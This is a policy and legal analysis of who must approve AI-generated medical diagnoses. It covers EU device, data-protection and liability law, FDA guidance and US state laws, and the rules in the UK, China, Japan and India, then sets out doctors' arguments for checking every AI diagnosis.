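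If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the deadline, it may go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A program launched in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. The exemption probably also covers hospitals that use the program, since the Act counts them among the "operators" it covers. However, many diagnostic programs change often, and a significant design change ends the exemption.

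The 2026 regulation also requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives patients protection equivalent to the AI Act's. The Commission may then limit the manufacturer's duties, including those in Article 14, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce errors in the use of their devices, but it contains nothing as specific as Article 14 on overriding a system or on automation bias. The Commission would therefore have trouble showing that the two laws offer equivalent protection on these points.

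The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law may bring a larger change. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections, A and B, and the proposal would move medical devices from A to B. Most of the Act's requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, would no longer apply to them directly. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* objects that Parliament and the member states agreed as recently as May 2026 to keep devices fully under the Act. TÜV-Verband represents testing organisations, which earn money from assessing devices, but its description of the legal effect is correct. The Commission could restore the requirements through further legislation, but nobody yet knows how many it would restore.

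The proposal also rewrites rule 11. According to AboutPharma, software that informs or guides treatment in non-serious situations would drop to class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance without a notified body. Such software would also fall outside Article 14, because AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if a notified body has to assess it. A chatbot for uncomplicated bladder infections might qualify for class I.

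Parliament's rapporteur published a draft report with more than 130 amendments on 1 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in its *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), does not expect the amendments to put much more software in class I. On 3 December the health committee adopted its position, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write AI rules tailored to medical devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

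### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so patients don't have to object first.

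A company would find it hard to argue that a diagnosis is only an assessment, with any decision coming later, when the result directly determines what happens next. This is the case with an all-clear or a diagnosis that leads straight to a prescription.

Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for contracts, authorisation by law and explicit consent, but for health data the company needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A contract for a 20-euro diagnosis is not enough by itself. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

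So a woman who wants a chatbot to tell her whether she has a bladder infection can explicitly consent to this. She must know what she is consenting to and have a real choice, which she probably lacks if her practice offers no other way to get an appointment. Her consent satisfies the GDPR but not the Heilpraktikergesetz.

Even if the patient consents, the company must let her ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. If one percent of a million patients asked for this and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 830 hours, compared with 83,000 for checking everyone. But review on request mostly helps people who already suspect an error, and a patient with a false all-clear has no particular reason to ask.

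### Does an unread signature count?

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might hire a doctor to click "approve" and argue that a human made the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with a related argument in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

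The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The woman could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated.

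The Court's reasoning applies fairly well to a company that sends risk scores to practices whose doctors almost always follow them. It applies less well when a hospital runs the software itself, because the patient can then hold one organisation accountable for both the score and the decision. The judgment also concerned contracts, and the Court has not yet decided how it applies to diagnoses.

In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider the relevant data, and must provide more than a token gesture. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, which had blocked drivers after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown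 their part to be much more than symbolic. On this reading, a doctor who approves a diagnosis without reading it does not take it out of Article 22. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues from medical ethics that oversight requires competence and independent judgement, and that having a person present is not enough.

Proving that a doctor didn't read the drafts is harder. If she approves 99 percent of them unchanged, she may be careless, or the program may be right 99 percent of the time. Her approval rate becomes weaker evidence as the software improves. An authority would need other evidence, such as how long she had each case open, whether she looked at earlier scans, and whether she rejected wrong drafts planted as a test.

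A conscientious doctor who usually agrees with the software is in a much better position under Article 22. She also "draws strongly" on its result in a sense, but she compares it with the patient's history and examination and would depart from it if they suggested a different diagnosis. It would be strange if Article 22 prohibited her from usually agreeing with a program that is usually right.

### Who pays when the program is wrong

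Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The old rules dated from the 1980s, and lawyers disputed whether they covered software that came without a physical object. The new rules explicitly cover software, including AI systems, however the manufacturer supplies it, according to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). They do not cover the mere content of digital files, such as e-books, according to the medical technology association BVMed (2026). A diagnostic chatbot therefore counts as a product, but a digital handbook with the same medical information does not.

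Germany has met the deadline of 9 December 2026. It published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October, and the act covers products placed on the market from 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The 1989 act still governs older products. Under the new rules, a substantial modification can make an existing product count as new. A small bug fix to a diagnostic program probably wouldn't do this, but retraining that changes which tumours the program finds might.

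Manufacturers also remain responsible for what they still control after the sale, for example through updates. The new act has no ceiling on liability, as the chambers of commerce point out in DIHK's *Product liability extended*. The 1989 act capped compensation for injuries from the same defect at 85 million euros. If a faulty update injured 2,000 patients, that cap would limit compensation to an average of 42,500 euros each.

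The man with chest pain whose program never asked about recent long flights doesn't have to show that the programmers were careless, but he must prove that the program was defective and that the defect harmed him. If he can make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of which questions the program asks. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective. The Bundestag extended disclosure to third parties such as suppliers and supervisory authorities, but the court doesn't presume a defect if they refuse. An expert can examine source code or training data without showing them to the other side.

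A wrong diagnosis doesn't by itself prove that a program is defective. A screening program with a sensitivity of 80 percent misses one cancer in five even when it works exactly as the manufacturer described. The court has to decide how much safety people were entitled to expect, which depends partly on the program's intended purpose. People can expect more from a program sold to issue all-clears on its own than from one sold to assist a radiologist. A manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to specify that a doctor must check each result, even if it doubts that the check will help much.

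But the doctor's signature does not protect the manufacturer from a claim over a defective program. Under the directive, another person's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. If the doctor carelessly approved the draft, the patient can claim full damages from either of them, and the two must then settle how to divide the cost.

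## Rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and Asia

The United States, like the EU, regulates diagnostic products separately from the medical profession. The FDA, a federal agency, decides whether a company may sell a diagnostic program, while the states license doctors and prosecute people who practise medicine without a licence. Britain, China, Japan and India each have their own arrangement, but in every country the question that matters to a patient is who, if anyone, must approve an AI diagnosis before she receives it.

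Many laws that seem to address whether a doctor must check every AI diagnosis instead restrict what AI may prescribe, deal with psychotherapy, or apply to insurers that refuse to pay for treatment.

### Who regulates diagnosis in the United States

Under New York's Education Law, as under German law, diagnosing a disease counts as practising medicine even if the person never treats it. In Texas, it counts only if the person publicly claims to be a physician or charges for the service, directly or indirectly. A free chatbot that never claims to be a doctor might fall outside the Texas definition, although a prosecutor could argue that its owner charges indirectly through advertising.

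The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reports that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allows a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. This is true of medicine in general, but the FDA has authorised a few devices that look for a single disease, such as diabetic eye damage, without a doctor reading the image.

The FDA often says it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, thinks AI makes medical practice hard to separate from the products the FDA does regulate, because a program's results depend on the staff who use it and how the hospital has trained them. If the FDA approves a program on the assumption that a radiologist checks its output, it is relying on a check it doesn't control.

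### The FDA guidance of January 2026

In 2016 Congress removed some software for doctors from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance issued on 6 January and replaced by a new version on 29 January. A program is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
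2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for example a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about a particular patient.

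Suppose a company sells a program for bladder infections that uses a patient's typed answers to give the doctor a list of possible diagnoses, with the symptoms and guideline passages that support each one. The program can probably meet all four conditions, in which case the company needs no permission from the FDA. If the same program sends its conclusion straight to the patient, it fails the third condition and is a device because its purpose is to diagnose. The FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software, including some that patients use, but a company can't count on that for a program that names diseases.

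A company can therefore avoid an FDA review by designing its software to keep a doctor in the loop. This gives it a strong reason to do so, whether or not the doctor improves the diagnoses.

The incentive is much weaker in radiology. A program that marks nodules on a lung scan fails the first condition, so it remains a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its output. A program that analyses a phone photo of a rash also fails it, because the FDA counts any picture analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image.

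The fourth condition concerns what the manufacturer intends and what the program shows, and it doesn't require anyone to review anything. The program stays exempt even if a doctor accepts the first item on every list without reading the reasons. The professional also doesn't have to be a doctor. The FDA's definition includes nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists, and state law determines which of them may diagnose.

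The 2026 guidance is less strict than the 2022 version it replaced. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that under the 2022 version, software could not be exempt if it gave a specific diagnosis or supported a time-critical decision. A program that named the most likely diagnosis did not qualify, although one that listed five possible diagnoses might. According to FDA slides on the new version, the agency's policy is not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single output when only one is clinically appropriate. If a patient's symptoms and test results leave only one sensible diagnosis, the program no longer has to list unlikely alternatives to avoid device regulation.

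This makes the output more sensible, but it may also make the check less thorough, because a doctor has to choose between five candidates but can accept a single answer without considering alternatives.

When the FDA announced the changes, its commissioner said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance issued on 6 January doesn't specifically mention AI. They also note that the agency published it without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance doesn't bind the FDA or companies, so a later commissioner could interpret the four conditions more strictly without a new act of Congress.

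The FDA does not check how often exempt software is wrong, so protection from its errors depends more on the professional's review and her liability under state law. Hospitals could also test the software themselves, but Cohen says that properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000, which many small hospitals cannot afford. He also says that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI.

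Software that advises patients without a doctor presumably remains under full FDA oversight, according to Hashem Zikry, an emergency doctor who works for an AI care company. But he complains in the Los Angeles Times that the most autonomous clinical AI is the least regulated, though on paper the opposite is closer to the truth. His complaint fits general chatbots better. Their makers don't offer them as diagnostic devices, so they reach millions of people without an FDA review or a doctor.

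### What state laws require

Texas has one of the clearest review requirements. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits that use, and they review all records created with AI according to standards set by the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell their patients that they use AI.

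This is close to case-by-case review, but the act requires the doctor to review "records" and doesn't explicitly require her to do so before the patient gets the result. A clinic might argue that its doctor could send out AI diagnoses in the morning and review the records in the evening. That reading would be risky, because diagnosis is the licensed activity and the doctor would be leaving it to a machine for most of the day. The act also applies only to practitioners, so the relevant rule for a software company without any is the general ban on unlicensed practice.

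Zikry lists Texas among the states that want to speed up the use of clinical AI, and New York and California among those that want to curb it. The Texas act fits neither group very well. It explicitly permits AI in diagnosis, which helps companies that sell to doctors, but it also requires human review, which hinders companies that want to do without doctors.

Illinois passed a stricter law in August 2025, but it covers only therapy. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The act defines therapy to include services that diagnose mental health conditions, so it restricts a therapy chatbot that tells a client she has depression, but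 not a program that diagnoses pneumonia.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, allows an insurer to refuse or reduce treatment as medically unnecessary only if a physician or another qualified professional makes that decision. Texas Senate Bill 815 forbids the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision. In these cases a doctor has usually diagnosed the patient already, and the dispute is over whether the insurer will pay.

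These laws let software approve treatment without a human check because a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money. The same approach doesn't work for diagnosis, where a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation and a false all-clear can delay a necessary one. Being positive or negative therefore doesn't by itself make a result safe to leave unchecked.

Under another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The legislature evidently expected some messages to go out without a provider's review. But the notice doesn't replace a medical licence, so a clinic can't use it to justify a diagnosis that no licensed person made.

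State authorities can also use older laws. The Spokesman-Review reports that Pennsylvania is suing character.ai, alleging that its chatbot illegally presents itself as a licensed medical professional. Such a suit is about impersonation. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's owner is practising medicine if the chatbot makes a diagnosis but says that it is a computer.

### New York's bill and Washington's plans

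Zikry describes proposed legislation in New York in 2026 that likens clinical AI to a doctor practising without a licence. He fears it could make it illegal for AI to give even basic medical guidance. One such bill, S7263, would prohibit a chatbot's owner from letting it give substantive advice that would amount to the crime of unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The owner could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

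Because the bill compares the chatbot with a person, it would not matter whether anybody at the company examined the patient, which would close the gap that the Heilpraktikergesetz leaves open in Germany. The comparison might also make the bill less sweeping than Zikry fears. A neighbour who says that people with bladder infections should drink plenty of water commits no crime, so a chatbot could presumably say it too. If the chatbot questions a woman about her symptoms and tells her that she has an infection, its owner would face liability. The bill does not generally require a doctor to approve AI diagnoses, but a company that wanted to offer them would have little choice but to get a doctor's approval.

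The federal government is moving in the other direction. According to The Spokesman-Review, it plans to award more than $50 million for research on conversational AI that can deliver heart care, so a chatbot might take the call when someone reports heart attack symptoms. The FDA has created a fast track for digital health technology, and officials are discussing how to regulate independent AI doctors. Amy Gleason, an adviser to the health secretary, compares this to self-driving cars, which took decades to move from test tracks to city streets.

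So far these are research grants, faster procedures and discussions. None of them gives software a medical licence, and FDA approval of an AI doctor would not by itself change the state laws on who may practise medicine. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, is therefore promoting a model bill that would let states set up pilot programmes like Utah's, in which AI renews prescriptions.

Prescribing has its own rules, and permission to prescribe doesn't include permission to diagnose. Someone who renews a prescription usually relies on a doctor's earlier diagnosis. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, but only if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved or cleared it.

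### The United Kingdom

British law has never reserved diagnosis for doctors the way German law does. The Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor, but it doesn't generally forbid other people to say what illness they think someone has, a freedom similar to the one Germany ended in 1939. A company whose chatbot diagnoses bladder infections in Britain would therefore not be practising medicine illegally merely because it has no doctor.

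Other laws still restrict what the program can do. It must comply with medical device rules, and only certain licensed professionals may prescribe antibiotics. For X-rays and CT scans, regulations from 2017 require a recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure. They are usually read as requiring a trained person to do the evaluation, so the program could not give a chest X-ray the all-clear without a person looking at it.

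British data protection law also has a version of the EU rule on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it for many decisions but kept stricter conditions for those based on health data. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. It would be hard to argue that a doctor who signed off an AI diagnosis without reading it was meaningfully involved.

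The rules on devices are about to change. In September 2025 the government's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission to advise on AI in health care. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main proposal for new AI models is staged authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in real use.

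HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first stage could take place at health care providers that can show they are ready for AI. For example, a hospital might use a new program for chest X-rays for a year while radiologists read every image and the manufacturer collects the cases where they disagree with the program. The MHRA would then have evidence from ordinary patients rather than from a test set in which disease is unusually common.

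Staged authorisation concerns how widely a company may sell its product, so it wouldn't necessarily end human review. Fuller authorisation could mean that more hospitals may use the program, with a radiologist still approving each result, or that the program may report some images alone. The comparison with a learner driver suggests the second meaning, since a driver who passes the test no longer needs anyone in the passenger seat, but the MHRA doesn't promise this in its summary of the proposal.

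In the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026), from a February meeting, the misleading phrase "earned autonomy" refers to a lighter review that manufacturers with a good record might go through before selling a product. The chair called the idea a prompt for discussion and said it was not under active development.

At another meeting, the commissioners did discuss autonomy for the AI itself. An article reproduced by Patient Safety Learning describes a paper on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, which proposed stricter controls for higher levels of autonomy. The commissioners advised that such systems should take on riskier work only after demonstrating their abilities over time, as human professionals do. A junior doctor, for example, is supervised on nearly every decision at first and gradually needs less supervision.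 The comparison is imperfect because a junior doctor remains the same person as she gains experience, while a software update can change how a program performs on every patient at once.

Most of what the commission heard from the public supports keeping a human involved. In Health Foundation workshops with 78 people, participants considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI, though accuracy was their top priority. These two priorities conflict if doctors make AI diagnoses less accurate by replacing correct results with wrong ones.

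The commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and health care providers to set out who is responsible for which safeguards, so that frontline staff who check the results are not "left carrying the full weight" after a program goes into use. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that between 77 and 88 percent of each group of respondents considered the liability rules insufficient or saw significant gaps in them.

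The commission's recommendations would tighten some controls and loosen others. It found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI programs to be in the lowest risk class, and it thinks some of these need more scrutiny before use. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that the commission also wants to clarify when certain low-risk decision support tools are not medical devices. If Britain drew that boundary where the FDA does, manufacturers would have the same incentive as in the United States to put a professional between the program and the patient.

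On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Accepting them did not immediately change any law, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The government has promised a draft implementation plan by the end of the year and a full one by spring 2027, according to *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), a report based on Reuters.

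Outside radiology, MHRA authorisation of an autonomous product could remove much of the legal obstacle to using it, because Britain has no general professional rule like Germany's.

### China, Japan and India

China's rules are among the most explicit. Its 2022 rules on supervising online diagnosis and treatment require doctors to verify their identity before they see patients, and prohibit AI software from impersonating a doctor or providing care in a doctor's place. The doctor who sees the patient must also write any prescription personally, and the rules forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

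The provision on prescriptions is stricter than the one on diagnosis. A doctor can let software suggest a diagnosis and then decide for herself, because the software hasn't replaced her. For prescriptions, the wording seems to prohibit even an automatic draft that the doctor approves, although one could argue that a draft is not yet a prescription.

Under measures from 2018, China also allows doctors to treat people online only for common or chronic diseases that a physical clinic has already diagnosed. A woman with her first bladder infection would have to visit a clinic, even if the online service used a doctor rather than a chatbot. The rules apply to medical institutions, so companies that describe their chatbots' answers as general health advice may fall outside them.

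The Chinese government is nevertheless promoting AI as an assistant. In a November 2025 policy paper, the national health commission and other ministries set a goal of AI support in nearly all primary care by 2030. Unless the rules change, a doctor will remain responsible for every diagnosis made with that support.

Japan reaches a similar result through an old law, Article 17 of its Medical Practitioners' Act, which allows only doctors to practise medicine. In a December 2018 notice on how the article applies to AI that supports diagnosis and treatment, the health ministry said that the program is a tool and that the doctor makes the judgement and bears final responsibility for it. The notice doesn't set a minimum time for the doctor's review or specify what she must look at.

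Article 20 of the same act forbids doctors from treating or prescribing for patients they haven't personally examined. The ministry accepts online examinations, but its guidelines do not allow consultations that consist only of text, photographs and recorded video. A Japanese doctor therefore couldn't use a system like g-AMIE to diagnose a patient from the transcript alone. She would also have to speak to the patient in real time, which would eliminate most of the time saved by asynchronous review.

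India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, part of doctors' professional regulations since 2020, do not allow AI platforms to counsel patients or prescribe medicines to them. The platforms may help a registered doctor evaluate, diagnose and manage a patient, but the doctor must deliver the final advice or prescription directly. If a platform breaks the rules, the medical regulator can blacklist it, which bars doctors from using it for telemedicine.

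The ban mentions counselling and prescribing but not diagnosis. In practice, a chatbot can hardly tell a woman that she has a bladder infection without counselling her. The Indian rule also requires the doctor to communicate with the patient herself, so approving the AI's advice is not enough. She can do this by text message, and sending an AI-written message under her own name may comply. It is less clear that she has communicated directly if the platform sends the message automatically after she clicks "approve". India's medical regulator replaced the underlying professional regulations in August 2023 but suspended the new ones within weeks and reinstated the old ones.

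The table compares the rules on diagnosis with those on other matters.

| Country | Who must approve an AI diagnosis before the patient receives it? | Rules on other matters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal rule requires approval. State licensing laws usually imply a licensed professional, and Texas requires practitioners to review AI-created records. | Illinois restricts AI in therapy. California and Texas restrict its use in insurers' refusals. |
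| United Kingdom | Nobody in general, but a trained person must evaluate each X-ray or CT scan. | Only certain licensed professionals may prescribe. |
| China | The doctor who treats the patient. | AI may not automatically generate prescriptions in online care. |
| Japan | A doctor, who bears final responsibility. | A doctor must examine the patient before prescribing. |
| India | A registered doctor, who must also advise the patient directly. | AI platforms may not prescribe. |

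## The case for a clinician checking every diagnosis

Doctors' organisations give the fullest reasons for having a doctor check every AI diagnosis. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) holds that doctors are always responsible for diagnosis and may not hand that responsibility over to an AI system. The German Society of Internal Medicine (DGIM) is slightly less absolute. Claus Vogelmeier, who chairs its commission on digital transformation, said on 1 December 2026 that letting AI make medical decisions without a doctor's control was still too risky (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *DGIM mahnt zu besonnenem Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2026). He said that AI may only add an opinion to a differential diagnosis, and that a doctor must always check it.

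The DGIM considers autonomous AI "still" too risky, so better evidence could change its position. According to *Generative KI in der Medizin* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026), the society accepts that AI can become part of everyday medicine once science has clearly proved its benefit and safety. The Bundesärztekammer's position is about responsibility, so better accuracy alone would not change it.

Other bodies ask for human control without clearly requiring a doctor to look at each case. Germany's society of family doctors, DEGAM, argued in February 2026 that digital initial assessment is effective and safe only in a system that family doctors lead. The World Health Organization says in its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. But it also describes a "human warranty", in which people supervise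 an algorithm at agreed critical points. A hospital could arguably provide that by supervising the system as a whole well.

Five arguments support checking every diagnosis. Some require a competent second look, while others require only that a person take responsibility for the result or talk to the patient about it.

### Facts the system was never given

A doctor may know something relevant about a patient that a diagnostic program was not given. For example, a 74-year-old man has lost six kilos in three months. A program given his age, weight and blood results ranks cancer high among the possible causes and suggests a scan. His family doctor knows that his wife, who did the cooking, died in the spring, so he may be eating less. The doctor may still order the scan, but she first asks him what he has been eating.

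The Bundesärztekammer says a diagnosis draws on a patient's life history and emotional state as well as medical knowledge. Its ethics commission adds that much of what doctors learn from experience never gets written down, so developers can't train software on it. Professor Braune of the Hasso Plattner Institute and Berlin's Charité hospital told a congress in May that language models lack context rather than knowledge, according to esanum's *Diabetes Kongress 2026* (2026).

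German doctors are using the same argument against part of the draft law on data and digital innovation. Under the draft, insurers could search patients' electronic records for health risks and write to the patients without involving their doctors. Erik Bodendieck, president of the medical chamber in Saxony, argues in the Bundesärztekammer's *Bewertung von Gesundheitsrisiken gehört in die Hände von Ärztinnen und Ärzten* that judging whether a finding means a risk is inseparable from medical treatment. For example, doctors prescribe propranolol for heart disease but also to prevent migraines, so software that checks only the prescription might warn an otherwise healthy woman with migraines about her heart.

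This is a good reason to check every case, not just the ones the program rates as uncertain. The program has no record that the widower's wife has died, so her death can't lower its confidence in its list or prompt it to refer him to a doctor.

But the argument holds only if the reviewer has information the program lacks. A family doctor often does, though a doctor in another city who reviews a g-AMIE transcript may have only what the patient typed, which the program also had. Doctors' advantage will also shrink as programs get access to complete records and collect better information from patients. Doctors would then have to rely on what they can observe in person, such as how a patient walks or whether he looks frightened.

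### Rare and borderline cases

The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) thinks predictions that AI will soon replace pathologists and radiologists rest on a misunderstanding. AI has proved able to solve common cases that are fairly easy to tell apart. In the association's view, the hard part is to avoid overlooking rare combinations of findings and to distinguish diseases that look alike but have different causes. It is particularly concerned about tumours, because some harmless growths look like cancer.

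A Spitz naevus is a harmless mole, most common in children, that can look very much like a melanoma under the microscope. If a pathologist mistakes a melanoma for a Spitz naevus, the cancer may spread. Suppose a program assesses 10,000 skin samples, 100 of which are borderline. It gets 9,890 of the 9,900 clear samples right, but only 50 of the borderline ones. Its overall accuracy is 99.4 percent, but 50 of its 60 errors are in the borderline 1 percent, which a pathologist would have examined most carefully.

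Vogelmeier also considers AI too risky for complex emergencies. A tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, can feel like a heart attack, which is far more common. A program that diagnosed a heart attack every time would usually be right, but the blood thinners doctors give for heart attacks can make a torn aorta fatal.

The check has to be done by someone competent to diagnose these particular cases. A general practitioner who looked over the skin samples would add nothing. If the program sent a pathologist only the 100 borderline samples out of 10,000, she could still miss unclear cases, because, as the Bundesärztekammer warns, an AI system may classify an unclear case as benign or as a completely different disease. Nobody would then know that the sample needed a second look. How often this happens depends on the program, and researchers can measure it.

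The argument works better for borderline tissue than for rare diseases. A family doctor may see a particular rare disease once in her career or never, while a language model has learned from many descriptions of it. The Bundesärztekammer adopted its statement in January 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. The DGIM acknowledged at its press conference in December 2026 that generative models do better than experienced doctors on selected questions, according to news.at's *KI in der Medizin*. Vogelmeier said there that not using AI can itself become a risk if AI demonstrably improves patients' outcomes.

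DGIM's *Von der Sprechstunde bis zur Krebsforschung* (2026) presents the argument that doctors need to be able to recall even more medical knowledge than before, so that they notice when an AI invents findings or relies on outdated guidelines. Many doctors who approve AI diagnoses today may not meet this demanding standard.

### One faulty model, many patients

The DGIM also asks how reliable a model is for older people with several illnesses if its developers trained it on data from younger people. Older people with pneumonia, for example, often have no fever. A model trained on younger patients may treat a normal temperature as good evidence against pneumonia and will make this mistake in every practice that uses it.

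Doctors miss pneumonia too. Suppose the program and a typical doctor each miss 20 percent of cases without fever. Among 10,000 such patients, each misses 2,000, so the program does no more harm at first. But when those patients fail to improve and go to another practice, a second doctor whose errors are independent of the first's misses only 20 percent of them, or 400. If the second practice uses the same program, it gives the same answer to the same symptoms, and all 2,000 patients remain undiagnosed.

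A doctor who checks the program can have the same effect as that second doctor, but only if her mistakes differ from the program's. The German rule for lung screening protects her independence by requiring her to read the scan first without the software. Her judgment is much less independent when she approves a finished draft. The ethics commission also warns that doctors who routinely use these systems may never gain the experience needed to correct them.

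Doctors can also share errors, because they learn from the same textbooks. For decades, many failed to recognise heart attacks in women whose symptoms didn't match the usual description. But one update can correct a shared software error everywhere, once system-level supervision has revealed it.

However, such supervision misses some errors. The ethics commission gives the example of a system that has learned from the outcomes of cancer patients and predicts a poor outlook for a new patient. Her doctors then relieve her symptoms instead of trying to cure her. If she dies, her death will make the prediction look correct, even if treatment would have saved her. A doctor who questioned the prediction before treatment began might prevent this.

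### Someone has to answer for the result

A woman asks a program about pain in her lower abdomen, and it wrongly diagnoses a stomach bug. She is pregnant, and the embryo is growing in a fallopian tube, which bursts the next day. She will want to know who decided that she was not in danger and why nobody asked whether she might be pregnant.

Braune points out that language models bear no clinical responsibility. At the DGIM's press conference, doctors said that their own decision is always what counts clinically, because they bear the medical and legal responsibility for it. This argument for human review is partly circular, since a legislature could make someone else responsible.

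The woman might want an explanation, compensation, or assurance that whoever made the mistake will face consequences. A company can explain its program's mistake and pay for it, and product liability law already makes manufacturers pay for defective software. The company has no medical licence to lose, but a regulator can take its product off the market. So on its own, the argument shows only that a named person or organisation must answer for the result. A clinic's medical director could do that without seeing the woman's case.

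Case-by-case review follows from this only if we add that nobody should answer for a decision she had no chance to influence. That principle is fair, but it can also count against the rule, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed, and they received much of the blame.

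A doctor who has 72 seconds for each AI-drafted diagnosis is in a similar position. Her name is on the diagnosis, but the manufacturer decided which questions the program asks and the hospital decided how many drafts she gets. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors should be able to give reasons for following or departing from an AI recommendation. In 72 seconds, she will rarely have any reason except that the draft looked plausible. She may also not know what to look for. Vogelmeier sees "extreme deficits" in doctors' AI skills.

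The Bundesärztekammer's ethics commission warns against leaving the whole burden to the individual doctor. It says doctors have to learn a system's limits and use it carefully, while hospitals have to choose suitable systems, train their staff, maintain the software and protect it from hackers. Independent tests should establish what data a system is based on and whether it works, and lawmakers should keep checking that the rules still fit the technology. Doctors also need a way to report problems to the hospital and the manufacturer. Georg Ertl, the DGIM's general secretary, similarly says that the principle of doing no harm must bind those who develop AI as much as those who use it.

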